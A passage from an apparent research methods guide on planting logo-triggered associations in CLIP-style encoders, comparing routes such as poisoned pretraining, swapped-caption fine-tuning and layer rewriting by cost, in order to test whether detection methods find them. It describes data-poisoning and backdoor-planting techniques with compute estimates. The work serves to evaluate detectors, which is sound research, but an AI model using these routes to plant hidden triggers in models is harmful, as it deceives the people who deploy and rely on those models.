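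When the method misses a logo, the researcher can use the answer key to find out which step failed. The researcher compares each component's activity on the same photographs with and without the logo. If no component separates the two, the dictionary lacks the logo. If a component does separate them but is missing from the list of suspicious components, the error is in the ranking. If switching that component off leaves the ASR unchanged, it detects the logo but is not what moves the image towards the target concept.

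### Matching the route to the question

The table assumes encoders about the size of a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B/16. The costs for fine-tuning and layer edits are estimates.

| Route | Cost of planting | Questions it can answer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining | 100 to 600 GPU-hours | Can the method find an association that formed together with the other features? How does the number of examples in pretraining affect this? | Affordable encoders are much less accurate than released ones |
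| Fine-tuning with swapped captions | 2 to 3 GPU-hours | Does the method work on a good encoder? How weak can the association get? How often does the method raise a false alarm? | The association forms late and tends to be strong |
| Fine-tuning with true captions and exceptions | 2 to 3 GPU-hours per attempt | Can the method find something closer to a natural shortcut? | Many attempts may fail to plant anything |
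| Rewriting one layer | probably minutes | Does the method identify the right direction and layer? | Nobody has shown that such a plant works in CLIP |
| Adding a lookup (EDT) | seconds | Does the method notice a change in behaviour that the trained layers do not represent? | Shows nothing about learned features |
| Unchanged encoder, logo in a linear probe's training images | no encoder training | Can the method find a shortcut that arises in the classifier? | The encoder itself has no planted association |

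For most tests, fine-tuning with swapped captions is the sensible place to start. If a method can't find a logo that changes nearly every prediction in a good encoder, there is little reason to plant anything subtler. If it succeeds, the next step is to fine-tune with true captions and exceptions, at first on a few models to see whether they learn to respond to the logo.

Pretraining is worth the compute for studying how features form or for checking results from fine-tuning. Training two seeds each of a planted model, an unrelated control and an unmodified copy would take about 600 GPU-hours on CC3M. If a method finds the logo in the fine-tuned encoders but misses it in pretrained ones with a similar ASR, it may depend on something specific to fine-tuning, though the pretrained encoders' lower accuracy could also explain the miss.

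Finding planted artifacts does not by itself show that a method can find natural ones. The easiest addition to the test is a natural case that other researchers have already documented, such as a released CLIP model's tendency to be misled by words on photographs. The researcher can then at least check whether the method finds this known shortcut.
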